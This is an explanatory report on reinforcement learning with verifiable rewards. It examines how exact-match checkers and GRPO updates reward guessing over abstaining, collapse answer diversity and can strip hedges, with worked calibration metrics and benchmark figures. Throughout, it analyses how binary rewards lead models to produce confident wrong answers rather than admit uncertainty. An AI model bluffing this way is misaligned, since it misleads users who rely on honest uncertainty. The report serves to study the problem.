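# Does Training Against Exact-Match Checkers Erode Calibrated Hedging and Honest Uncertainty?

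## How checkers grade answers and how a model can express doubt

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on questions whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a question, the program compares the final answer with a stored one, and training makes responses that passed more likely. Developers use RLVR mostly for mathematics and programming, and it produced the "reasoning models" that work through a problem at length before answering.

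A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A model that is often wrong can still be well calibrated if its confidence is low enough to match. The worry about RLVR is that rewarding only correct answers makes a model less calibrated and less likely to write "probably" or "I don't know" where that would be accurate. Whether it does depends partly on which signs of doubt are measured, because doubt can show in several places in a model's output, and these do not always change together.

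### From a question to a reward

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly released models. Until then, reinforcement learning for chat models had mostly relied on a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which responses people prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced that network with a short program. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the program compares the last number in the response with the stored answer and gives 10 points for a match and 0 otherwise. The value of 10 came from pilot runs, and most later work uses 1.

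A model might be asked, "You roll two fair dice. What is the probability that they add up to 7?", with 1/6 as the stored answer. The prompt tells it to reason first and then put its final answer in a marked place, such as a box or a pair of tags. The model writes that six of the 36 outcomes add up to 7, and boxes 1/6. The checker extracts the contents of the box, normalises them (by removing stray spaces, for instance) and compares the result with the stored answer. It returns 1 here, but would return 0 if the box held 1/8. The checker compares only what is in the box, so writing "I am not certain of this count" outside it doesn't change the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) adds a second reward of equal weight for following the required format, but that reward depends on the tags, not the content.

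The term "exact match" covers checkers of varying strictness. One checker in the documentation of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, uses an add-on called math-verify, if present, to test whether two expressions are mathematically equivalent, and otherwise compares the two strings after stripping whitespace. On the dice question, 6/36 passes the equivalence test but fails the string comparison. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 correct answers in equivalent forms and ran them through four checkers, two of which were configurations of math-verify. The share accepted ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the wrongful rejections in math-verify's default configuration, where a trailing full stop could be enough to cause one. Another checker wrongly accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000, because it allowed a relative error of one part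 in ten thousand.

Xin trained no models, and real responses do not contain these variants in equal proportions, so the percentages describe the checkers and not the noise in any particular training run. Still, a checker that can misgrade an answer because of a full stop cannot be relied on to parse "probably 1/6".

The reward then has to change the model. A common algorithm for this is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), at that point with a learned reward model supplying the scores. Its predecessor, PPO, needs an extra network to estimate how much reward to expect on each question. GRPO gets the same baseline from a group of attempts:

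1. Sample a group of complete responses, called rollouts, to one question. DeepSeek-R1 used 16 per question and DeepSeekMath 64.
2. Let the checker give each rollout its reward.
3. Turn each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation.
4. Adjust the model so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

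If the group's rewards have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, a rollout $i$ with reward $r_i$ has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Suppose eight rollouts attempt the dice question and two of them box 1/6. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes samples above the group average more likely and samples below it less likely, as *COPO* (2025) explains. If all eight rollouts are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes no learning signal, as *RePO* (2025) points out. The model therefore learns from the questions it gets right some of the time, which are also the ones where it has most reason to doubt its answers.

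In the outcome-reward version, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout receives the same advantage. Training therefore pushes the probabilities of the arithmetic, the boxed answer and any "I think" in the same direction.

Implementations differ. The original algorithm limits the size of each update and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), which this report discusses later, drops both the drift penalty and the division by the standard deviation. DeepSeek's results show the scheme's appeal. During training, its first model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

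### Five ways doubt can show

Say the trained model now answers 1/6. There are at least five ways to find out how sure it is.

Token confidence is the probability that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. It can be computed for every response, but the result depends on how the token probabilities are combined. If an answer consists of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36, the geometric mean 0.60 and the plain average 0.65. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, use the product, while Damani and colleagues use the average. The text before the answer matters even more. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five models on four datasets fixed and computed the geometric mean for each answer twice, first after a bare question and then after the prompt that had produced the answer. Mean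 token confidence rose from 0.149 to 0.732. Damani and colleagues note that a reasoning model has usually reached its answer in its reasoning before it writes the final answer, so the last step is close to copying and the probabilities are high.

Sampling confidence avoids this problem by having the model answer from scratch each time. An evaluator asks the same question repeatedly and uses the share of answers that agree as the model's confidence. If seven out of ten answers are 1/6, the confidence in 1/6 is 70%. This requires ten responses instead of one.

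Readers of the response can't see either of these numbers, but they can see stated confidence, such as "80%" written beside the answer. Plain RLVR doesn't train a model to state its confidence, so researchers have to prompt for it. Damani and colleagues appended an unfinished sentence about confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 and recorded how their RLVR-trained model completed it. Stated confidence can differ greatly from token probabilities. In the models tested in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), stated confidence was on average 25 to 60 percentage points higher than token confidence for the same answers.

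Hedges express doubt in ordinary language, with phrases such as "probably" or "I am not sure, but". Scoring them requires turning words into numbers, and readers disagree about which numbers fit. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages to judge from an AI's wording how likely it seemed to consider its answer correct. Each annotator gave a range, because a single number would have hidden the vagueness of the wording. Italian and Hindi speakers gave the weakest expressions higher values than speakers of the other five languages did.

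A model abstains when it declines to answer a question. Abstention shows only whether the model answered or declined, without giving a probability, and its value depends on which questions the model declines. If a model declined half its questions at random, its abstentions would be unrelated to which questions it was likely to get wrong.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, say that such signals "are not interchangeable" and that an evaluation should say which one it tests. Terranova and colleagues compared token confidence, sampling confidence, stated confidence and hedges on the same multiple-choice questions, across 23 base and instruction-tuned models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, generally made calibration worse for token and sampling confidence and better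 for stated confidence and hedges. Instruction tuning is not RLVR, so this does not settle how training against a checker affects calibration, but it does show that one signal can't be inferred from another. A claim that training erodes calibration therefore needs to specify the signal. A model could stop writing "probably" and still have token probabilities that separate its right answers from its wrong ones, or it could state reasonable percentages and never decline a question.

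Even then, whether stated or token confidence appears better calibrated can depend on how token confidence is measured. When Kim and Kang changed only the context in which they read token confidence, the answer flipped in 8 of their 20 combinations of model and dataset.

### Three scores on ten answers

Scoring is mechanical once every answer has a confidence and has been marked right or wrong. Suppose a model gives ten answers. It states 90% confidence in five of them and gets four right, and it states 60% confidence in the other five and gets two right. It gets six of the ten right overall and is somewhat overconfident in both groups.

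Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. The first group has a gap of 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 and the second a gap of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.15, where 0 is a perfect score.

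The Brier score skips the bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $q_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(q_i - y_i)^2$$

Each right answer at 90% gets a penalty of 0.01, and the wrong one gets 0.81. At 60%, a right answer gets 0.16 and a wrong one 0.36. The ten penalties add up to 2.25, so the score is their average, 0.225, and lower is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. Some researchers have since built this property into the training reward.

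AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has 90% confidence and the wrong one 60% in 12 of those pairs, the two are tied in 10, and the order is reversed in 2. The AUROC is therefore (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. A model could halve all its confidences and keep the same AUROC, because only their order matters.

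The table puts this model beside others that attach one fixed confidence to everything.

| Confidence on ten answers | Right answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five, 60% on five | 6 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 60% on all | 6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 100% on all | 6 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 100% on all, after accuracy rises | 8 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The model that says 60% every time has the best ECE of these because its stated confidence matches its average accuracy, but that confidence doesn't distinguish the four wrong answers from the correct ones. *CALIBER* (2026) gives this case as the reason for reporting AUROC beside ECE and the Brier score. The Brier score does rank the first model ahead, but only slightly.

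### The model that is always certain

The last two rows of the table matter more for RLVR. If a model claims 100% for every answer, all its answers fall into the top bin, where confidence is 1, and so

$$\text{ECE} = 1 - \text{accuracy}$$

If a model claims 100% confidence in every answer, its ECE equals its error rate. So does its Brier score, because each right answer scores 0 and each wrong one scores 1. If training then raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, both scores halve, from 0.40 to 0.20. A chart of either would show calibration improving, even though the model still claims 100% every time and has learned nothing about when to doubt itself. Its AUROC stays at 0.5. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) describes the same problem, noting that uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE where accuracy is high.

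Damani and colleagues trained a model very close to this one. They used Qwen2.5-7B, which has seven billion parameters, and trained it on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with exact string match as the checker. The trained model was right 63.0% of the time. Its stated confidence had an ECE and a Brier score of 0.37, both equal to the error rate, and an AUROC of 0.50. On six other datasets its average accuracy was 53.9%, and the ECE and Brier score were both 0.46, again equal to the error rate to two decimal places. Yet the average probability of the same model's answer tokens on HotpotQA had an AUROC of 0.72, so the token probabilities still carried a fair amount of information about which answers were wrong, while the stated confidence carried none. The ECE was nearly the same for both, at 0.36 for the token probabilities and 0.37 for the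 stated confidence.

Ma and colleagues note that ECE "may decrease trivially as accuracy improves" during reinforcement learning, and they add a variant, positive calibration error, which measures overconfidence by counting only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. For the always-certain model, this variant also equals the error rate, because the model's single bin is overconfident. Comparing ECE with the error rate and AUROC is more informative. If ECE and the error rate fall together while AUROC stays at 0.5, the model has become more accurate but its confidence remains uninformative.

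## What a right-or-wrong reward pays for

Suppose a model's best candidate answer has probability $p$ of being right. If the model gives that answer, its reward is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is $p$. If it writes "I don't know", the text doesn't match the stored answer and the reward is 0. Guessing therefore has a higher expected reward whenever $p$ is above 0.

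With $p = 0.3$, a hundred guesses earn about 30 points and produce about 70 wrong answers, while a hundred abstentions earn nothing. With $p = 0.02$, the guesses earn about 2 points and produce about 98 wrong answers. Most people would rather hear "I don't know" than an answer that is wrong 98 times out of 100, but a reward that gives 0 to both wrong answers and abstentions can't reflect that preference. OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) applies the argument to a birthday the model doesn't know. A random date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, so guessing still has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

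Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove the general result that if a language model test has a binary grader and a finite list of plausible responses, at least one response has a higher expected score than any abstention. A grader is binary if it scores every response 0 or 1, gives every abstention 0, and gives at least one other response 1. The test-taker knows that the grader is binary but has only beliefs about which response is right. The plausible responses' probabilities of being right add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is above 0. With $N$ possible answers, the most likely one is right with probability at least $1/N$.

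The proof holds for any beliefs, so even a perfectly calibrated model would maximize its expected score by guessing. The proof requires abstentions to score 0, which isn't true of every question. In BBQ, a test of social bias that Kalai and colleagues mention, "I don't know" is often the listed correct answer. The proof also defines $p$ as the probability that the grader accepts the answer, which can differ from the probability that the answer is correct. A checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers, like the one that accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000, makes the expected score for guessing slightly higher than the chance of being correct would justify.

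### From a test score to a training reward

Test scores affect models indirectly. Developers choose data, algorithms and finished models partly by benchmark results, and Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy scores therefore steer them towards models that guess. In RLVR the score acts directly on the model's weights. *F-GRPO* (2026) writes the usual reward as

$$R = R_w + (R_c - R_w)\,\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]$$

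where $R_c$ is typically 1 and $R_w$ is 0 or −1. A value of −1 looks like a penalty for wrong answers, but an abstention isn't correct either, so it also gets −1. A guess then earns $2p - 1$ on average, which is still more than −1. Because GRPO normalises rewards within each group, both versions produce the same advantages. To discourage guessing, a penalty has to treat errors and abstentions differently, as some of the rewards discussed later do.

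The ranking of guessing above abstaining carries over from tests to training. The model doesn't even need to know the scoring rule, because the update compares the responses for it. But the proof only identifies the best response, and training can only reinforce or discourage responses that the model actually samples. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive the expected advantages for a group that mixes a response with a sure payoff and attempts that may fail. They subtract the group's mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. If $k$ of $n$ rollouts abstain and a correct answer pays 1, their formula becomes

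$$A_{\text{abstain}} = -\frac{n-k}{n}\,p, \qquad A_{\text{guess}} = \frac{k}{n}\,p$$

In a group of eight rollouts where two abstain and each guess has probability $p = 0.3$ of being right, each abstention has an expected advantage of −0.225 and each guess has one of +0.075. At $p = 0.02$ these become −0.015 and +0.005, so the push away from abstaining is 15 times weaker but has the same direction. The push also occurs less often, because a group gives no signal if all six guesses are wrong. At least one guess is right in 88% of groups at $p = 0.3$, but in only 11% at $p = 0.02$.

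A right-or-wrong reward can directly discourage abstention only if some rollouts abstain. If a model attempts every maths problem in training, the reward doesn't directly discourage it from saying "I don't know", so the incentive argument alone can't predict how maths training will affect its answers on other subjects, such as history.

When a model sometimes answers and sometimes abstains, training can shift it far towards whichever response earns more reward. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths, with a penalty for errors large enough that abstaining earned more reward on average. In both runs at that setting, the model ended up answering at most 3% of new problems, although its answers had been right about 70% of the time before training. A plain exact-match checker, which has no such penalty, favours answering instead.

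### Four doubtful answers to one question

Abstaining is only one way to express doubt, and how the reward affects the others depends on which part of the response the checker uses. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* contains a complete checker for maths training. The checker keeps the last 300 characters of the response, finds the last "Answer:" and takes the rest of that line. It then removes spaces, common units and some formatting, and tests whether the result equals the stored answer, cleaned in the same way. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

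The table applies that code to the previous section's dice question, whose stored answer is 1/6. The last column gives the reward for the same response with the doubt removed.

| Response | Text compared with "1/6" | Reward | Reward without the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer: I don't know" | Idon'tknow | 0 | 1 if the guess is right, otherwise 0 |
| "I may have miscounted." and, on the next line, "Answer: 1/6" | 1/6 | 1 | 1 |
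| "Answer: probably 1/6" | probably1/6 | 0 | 1 |
| "Answer: 1/6" and, on the next line, "Confidence: 60%" | 1/6 | 1 | 1 |

Under a right-or-wrong reward, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. The checker in PyTorch's documentation produces the same ranking with different numbers. It gives 1 for a correct answer inside the answer tags and 0.1 for any other text there, as a reward for following the format. "I don't know" inside the tags gets 0.1, the same as a wrong number, while a guess with probability $p$ of being correct gets $0.1 + 0.9p$ on average. A model that declines in ordinary prose without the tags gets 0, less than it would get for making up a number inside them.

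A hedge in the prose doesn't change the reward, so the model gains nothing by hedging only the answers it is unsure of. NVIDIA's code has one accidental exception, because it keeps only the last 300 characters of a response. If the caveats after the answer run long enough, the answer is cut off and the response scores 0.

A qualification inside the answer field usually breaks the match, but formatting can prevent this. NVIDIA's checker keeps only what follows the last equals sign, so "I think P = 1/6" passes. It also keeps only the text between dollar signs, which mark mathematics in LaTeX, so it drops the "probably" from "probably $1/6$". Xin's audit got a rough measure of how often extra words matter by putting "The answer is" in front of correct answers. Three checkers accepted between 28% and 49% of them. That prefix expresses no doubt, and Xin classifies the rejections as differences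 in what each checker is designed to accept, not as defects.

Training prompts often tell the model to put nothing but the answer in the answer field. One prompt in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) asks for reasoning first and then "only the final answer" inside the tags. Under that prompt, a model can move "probably" out of the field without losing reward. A second prompt, for training models to answer directly, forbids any preamble, explanation or reasoning, which leaves no permitted place for a hedge. A vaguer answer, such as "sometime in autumn", also fails even when it is true, because it doesn't match the stored date. The section on approximate answers discusses this problem.

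The checker never uses the stated percentage as a measure of confidence, so the model would have received the same reward for writing 5% or 99% on that line. With slightly different wording, the line can even get the answer marked wrong, because NVIDIA's code would read "Confidence in my answer: 60%" as a new final answer of 60%.

A right-or-wrong reward discourages "I don't know" and qualifications inside the answer field, but hedges in the prose and stated percentages don't affect it. The incentive is therefore a reason to expect fewer abstentions after training, though not to expect hedges to disappear or stated confidence to rise. If either of those happens, something else must explain it, such as the mechanics of the update or the lack of any reward for keeping hedges and stated confidence accurate.

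### Higher accuracy with more errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the 2026 paper, describes two hypothetical models with the same knowledge. Model A indicates when it is unsure, while Model B always guesses. Model B has higher accuracy because some of its guesses are right.

Two OpenAI models from 2025 come fairly close to this pair. The 2026 paper tested them on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

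| SimpleQA result | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Incorrect | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| Not attempted | 2.6% | 63.2% |
| Correct among attempted | 21.1% | 43.5% |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy. It attempted 60.6 percentage points more of the questions and gave 4.6 points more correct answers and 56.0 points more wrong ones, or about twelve extra errors for each extra correct answer. If accuracy were the training reward, o4-mini's behaviour would receive an average reward of 0.206 per question and GPT-5-mini's 0.160.

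OpenAI's blog post gives earlier figures for the same comparison. o4-mini got 24% correct and 75% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 22% correct and 26% wrong. The percentages differ from those in the later run, but the ranking is the same. Unlike the imaginary pair, these models differ in more than their willingness to guess, so the comparison can't show which training reward made one of them more cautious. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy seems to come mostly from abstaining, since its accuracy rose to 21.8%, against 20.2% for o4-mini, when the models were told that only correct answers would earn credit.

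Wei and colleagues designed SimpleQA with abstention in mind. Their ideal model answers as many questions correctly as it can and skips those it isn't confident about, and they report accuracy among attempted questions as well as overall accuracy. Yet their grading ignores hedges much as a checker does. A response counts as correct if it contains the right answer and doesn't contradict it, and as incorrect if it contradicts the right answer, "even if the contradiction is hedged". *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which builds on this grading scheme, notes that guessing is the best strategy for plain accuracy, while accuracy among attempted questions favours abstaining.

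The choice of score still affects which model comes first. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked xAI's Grok 4 first for accuracy on its factual test AA-Omniscience, but ranked Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus first on an index that subtracts points for errors. On the company's more recent *All evaluations* page, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 67%, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads the index with 44 points to Fable's 43.

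### How many benchmarks give credit for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues also examined how common right-or-wrong grading was on four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025, which together used ten benchmarks. According to the table in their 2025 preprint, nine of the ten give no credit for "I don't know". Some are multiple-choice exams, such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro. Others, such as the mathematics sets MATH and Omni-MATH, compare a final answer with a reference, and SWE-bench runs tests on the model's code.

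The exception is WildBench, in which a language model rates responses to real user requests from 1 to 10. Even there, an honest "I don't know" could score below a partly invented answer, because the rubric gives 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't meaningfully help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues add that language-model graders, which several of the ten benchmarks use, sometimes accept long answers that are wrong, which further encourages bluffing.

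Ten benchmarks are a small sample, chosen for their prominence. HELM, the evaluation project behind one of the four leaderboards, contains hundreds of tests, and a fraction of them allow "I don't know". But at least one of the nine benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining, MATH, is also used in RLVR, where PyTorch's checker turns the same dataset into a training reward.

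## How the training update concentrates answers and can remove hedges

Suppose a hundred questions each have the same two candidate answers, A and B. A is correct for 60 of them and B for 40, and a model has learned nothing that distinguishes the two groups. The model can vary only how often it answers A, and the best frequency depends on the training objective.

### Predicting the answer and earning the reward

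A base model learns to predict text. Its loss on each piece of text is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that text. If the model gives A probability $q$ and sees the correct answer to each question, its average loss is

$$L(q) = -0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q)$$

The average log loss is lowest at $q = 0.6$, where it equals 0.67. At $q = 0.99$ it is 1.85, because each of the 40 questions with answer B then has a loss of 4.6.

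With an exact-match checker, the expected reward is

$$J(q) = 0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

This is a straight line that is highest at $q = 1$. A model that answers A 60% of the time earns 0.52 per question, while one that always answers A earns 0.60. The second model has a sampling confidence of 100% but is right 60% of the time.

Training approaches that point through policy-gradient steps, which make each sampled answer more likely in proportion to its reward. Let $z$ be the model's score for A relative to B, so that $q = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Raising $z$ increases the log-probability of A at rate $1-q$ and lowers that of B at rate $q$. The model samples A with probability $q$ and earns 0.6 for it on average, and it samples B with probability $1-q$ and earns 0.4. The average step is therefore

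$$0.6\,q(1-q) - 0.4\,q(1-q) = 0.2\,q(1-q)$$

Prediction training instead moves $z$ by $0.6 - q$. The table compares the two steps.

| Current probability of A | Step from prediction loss | Step from reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.10 | +0.050 |
| 0.60 | 0 | +0.048 |
| 0.90 | −0.30 | +0.018 |
| 0.99 | −0.39 | +0.002 |

Prediction training stops at 0.6 and corrects any overshoot. The reward step gets smaller as $q$ approaches 1, but it never changes direction.

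Some versions of GRPO penalize drift from a reference copy of the model, which keeps the optimal probability of answering A below 1. If the reference copy answers A 60% of the time and the penalty has strength $\beta$, the best policy answers A with probability $q$, where $q/(1-q) = 1.5\,e^{0.2/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, $q$ is about 92%, still far above 60%. Ma and colleagues, who measured rising token confidence during GRPO training, set the penalty to zero.

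Real training questions differ in their wording, so a model can eventually learn each answer separately. It would then be certain and correct on all hundred, and the 60/40 problem would return only with new questions it can't tell apart.

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports this kind of concentration in practice. The entropy of the model's output distribution, which measures how spread out it is, fell steadily during reinforcement learning, and the responses became more alike. Most of the fall came from high-reward samples. The GRPO model's advantage over its supervised starting point also shrank when each model could submit the best of many attempts. This suggests that part of the gain came from more often producing good answers that the earlier model could already produce.

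### Why base models are calibrated over meanings

Prediction loss applies to tokens, but a reader cares about what an answer means. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why a base model can be calibrated over meanings even though no part of its training groups strings by meaning. They measure the sampling confidence of the most common answer, counting different wordings as the same answer.

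Suppose that on a set of questions, a base model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, but that answer is right for only 60% of the questions. The model could lower its loss by making every wording of that answer slightly less likely whenever its confidence is 70%. If there are only two possible answers, lowering the probability of the most common one from 70% to 60% cuts the average loss from 0.696 to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They assume, with partial theoretical support, that pretraining already makes such adjustments when they are easy to learn.

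Whether the adjustment is easy to learn depends on how early the model can predict what it will answer. It writes one token at a time, so it has to start shifting probabilities at the first token, before it has produced an answer. It can do this if the question alone is enough to predict the distribution of its answers, even if it can't predict which answer is correct.

The theory therefore predicts good calibration for base models that answer immediately, but makes no such prediction for models that were trained on other objectives or that reason at length before answering. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in over 650 evaluations of base and instruction-tuned models from four families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions, drew 50 responses per question, and asked for a short phrase, a full sentence or a chain of reasoning.

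Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence, including those with under a billion parameters. Many instruction-tuned models were not, and they were usually overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example responses, both trained with prediction loss, were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through DPO, a form of preference tuning. This supports the idea that the objective matters, but it doesn't measure the effect of a checker, because DPO trains on preferences between responses. The other instruction-tuned models don't isolate that effect either, because they had gone through various mixtures of training. The theory also allows for a model to stay calibrated after reinforcement learning.

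Base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on maths. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, yet it often made up only a modest share of the samples. If answers that appear in 70% of samples are right 98% of the time, training that raises their share to 98% would improve calibration. RLVR usually trains models that reason before answering, so concentrating their answers can at first correct underconfidence, and it causes overconfidence only once the share exceeds the accuracy.

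Nakkiran and colleagues also checked the proposed mechanism more directly. They trained small add-on modules for several Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of each model's answers to grade-school maths problems. Where the module predicted this distribution well, the model tended to be well calibrated. The distribution was hardest to predict when the model reasoned before answering, as expected if the reasoning determines the answer.

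### Does the best policy keep only one response?

Ma and colleagues make a stronger claim about reward maximisation. According to their Proposition 4.1, if the objective has no term that favours variety, any policy with the highest expected accuracy gives probability 1 to a single correct trajectory, meaning one complete response, including the reasoning.

The proof treats training as a linear programme. Expected accuracy is the sum of the probabilities of the correct responses. The probabilities of all responses, correct or not, can't be negative and must add up to 1. A linear function under these constraints reaches its maximum at a corner, where one response has all the probability.

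That shows that one such corner is optimal, but other policies can be optimal too. For example, two responses could correctly answer the question about the chance that two dice add up to 7. One counts six outcomes out of 36. The other reasons that, whatever the first die shows, exactly one face of the second completes a 7. A policy that uses each response half the time has an expected reward of 1, as does a policy that always counts outcomes. Ma and colleagues show in their appendix that any distribution over correct responses reaches the maximum, and they get a single trajectory only by considering just the corners.

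An optimal policy never produces a wrong response. If each question has one stored answer, all the policy's responses to a question end in equivalent answers, so its sampling confidence is 100%. Its reasoning, wording and hedges can still vary. Its token confidence can also be low if it is measured as the probability of the whole response. For example, a policy that spreads its probability evenly over a thousand correct responses gives each one a probability of 0.001.

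On the training question, a sampling confidence of 100% is also accurate, because the policy is always right. To explain overconfidence, Ma and colleagues consider new inputs. A model's scores change continuously with its input, so a model that is nearly certain on one question will also be nearly certain on sufficiently similar ones. But a small change to the question can make the same answer wrong. If the dice must add up to 8 instead of 7, the correct answer changes from 1/6 to 5/36. This explains how confident errors can arise, but not how similar the questions must be or how often the model will get them wrong.

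Training favours correct responses that are already common, even though the optimum doesn't require it. If each response $y$ has its own score, the average policy-gradient step for that score is $\pi(y)(R(y) - J)$, where $\pi(y)$ is the response's probability, $R(y)$ its reward and $J$ the average reward. Suppose two correct responses have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and the remaining 0.6 belongs to wrong ones. $J$ is 0.4, so the steps are 0.18 and 0.06. The more common response gets the larger increase, so the gap between the two widens. Once nearly all responses are correct, both steps shrink towards zero, so the model can keep using several correct solutions.

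### How training can remove a hedge that earns nothing

The same kind of calculation shows how training can remove hedges that the checker ignores. This is a derivation from the update rule, and experiments have only partly tested it.

Suppose GRPO samples eight rollouts for a question and four are correct. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. Four of the rollouts open with "I'm not sure, but", and only one of those is correct. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so the hedged openings receive a total of 1 − 3 = −2. The four direct openings, three of them in correct rollouts, receive +2. The update therefore makes the hedge less likely, even though the hedge itself doesn't affect the checker's score.

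If $h_c$ and $h_w$ are the shares of correct and wrong rollouts that open with a hedge, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average step for hedging is

$$s\,(h_c - h_w)$$

In this group it is 0.5 × (0.25 − 0.75) = −0.25. If the opening is a single choice between hedging and not hedging, one update with a step size of 1 lowers the probability of hedging from 50% to about 44%.

The result depends on where the hedge appears. Suppose the model instead adds a caveat after its answer, in one of the four correct rollouts and three of the four wrong ones. The caveats again receive a total advantage of −2, but the average step is now zero because a caveat added after the answer can't change the reward. Among the correct rollouts, the one with a caveat makes caveats more likely with a weight of 0.75, and the three without one make them less likely with a weight of 0.25 each. These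 effects cancel, and so do the corresponding ones for the wrong rollouts.

Caveats would then become rarer mainly because there would be fewer wrong answers. If accuracy rose from 50% to 75% and the caveat rates for right and wrong answers stayed the same, the share of responses with a caveat would fall from 50% to 37.5%. The model would be no less honest, since each wrong answer would be as likely to carry a caveat as before. However, the reward doesn't hold these rates steady, so sampling noise or side effects of other updates could change them in either direction.

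The update can even make a hedge in the middle of the reasoning more common. Suppose five of the eight rollouts take a doubtful step. Four of them continue with "wait, let me check", and one of these finds the error and gets the right answer. The fifth continues without checking and gets the wrong answer. The other three rollouts never take the doubtful step and are correct. As before, hedges appear in one correct rollout and three wrong ones. But the update makes "wait" more likely after a doubtful step, because checking led to the right answer one time in four, while the one rollout that didn't check was wrong.

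The update discourages a hedge only if responses that hedge at a given point do worse than responses that don't hedge there. A higher rate of hedging in wrong rollouts is therefore not enough to make hedges decline.

### What happens to words of doubt in experiments

Hedges tend to be more common in wrong responses. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that hedges and words such as "alternatively" are much more common in incorrect responses, and *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026) reports the same for two training methods. Part of such a difference can come from hard questions, which produce both more hedges and more errors. GRPO only compares rollouts for the same question, so that part doesn't affect its update. Hedging is also a weak sign of error. In *Wrong with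 Confidence*, the presence and strength of hedging separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56.

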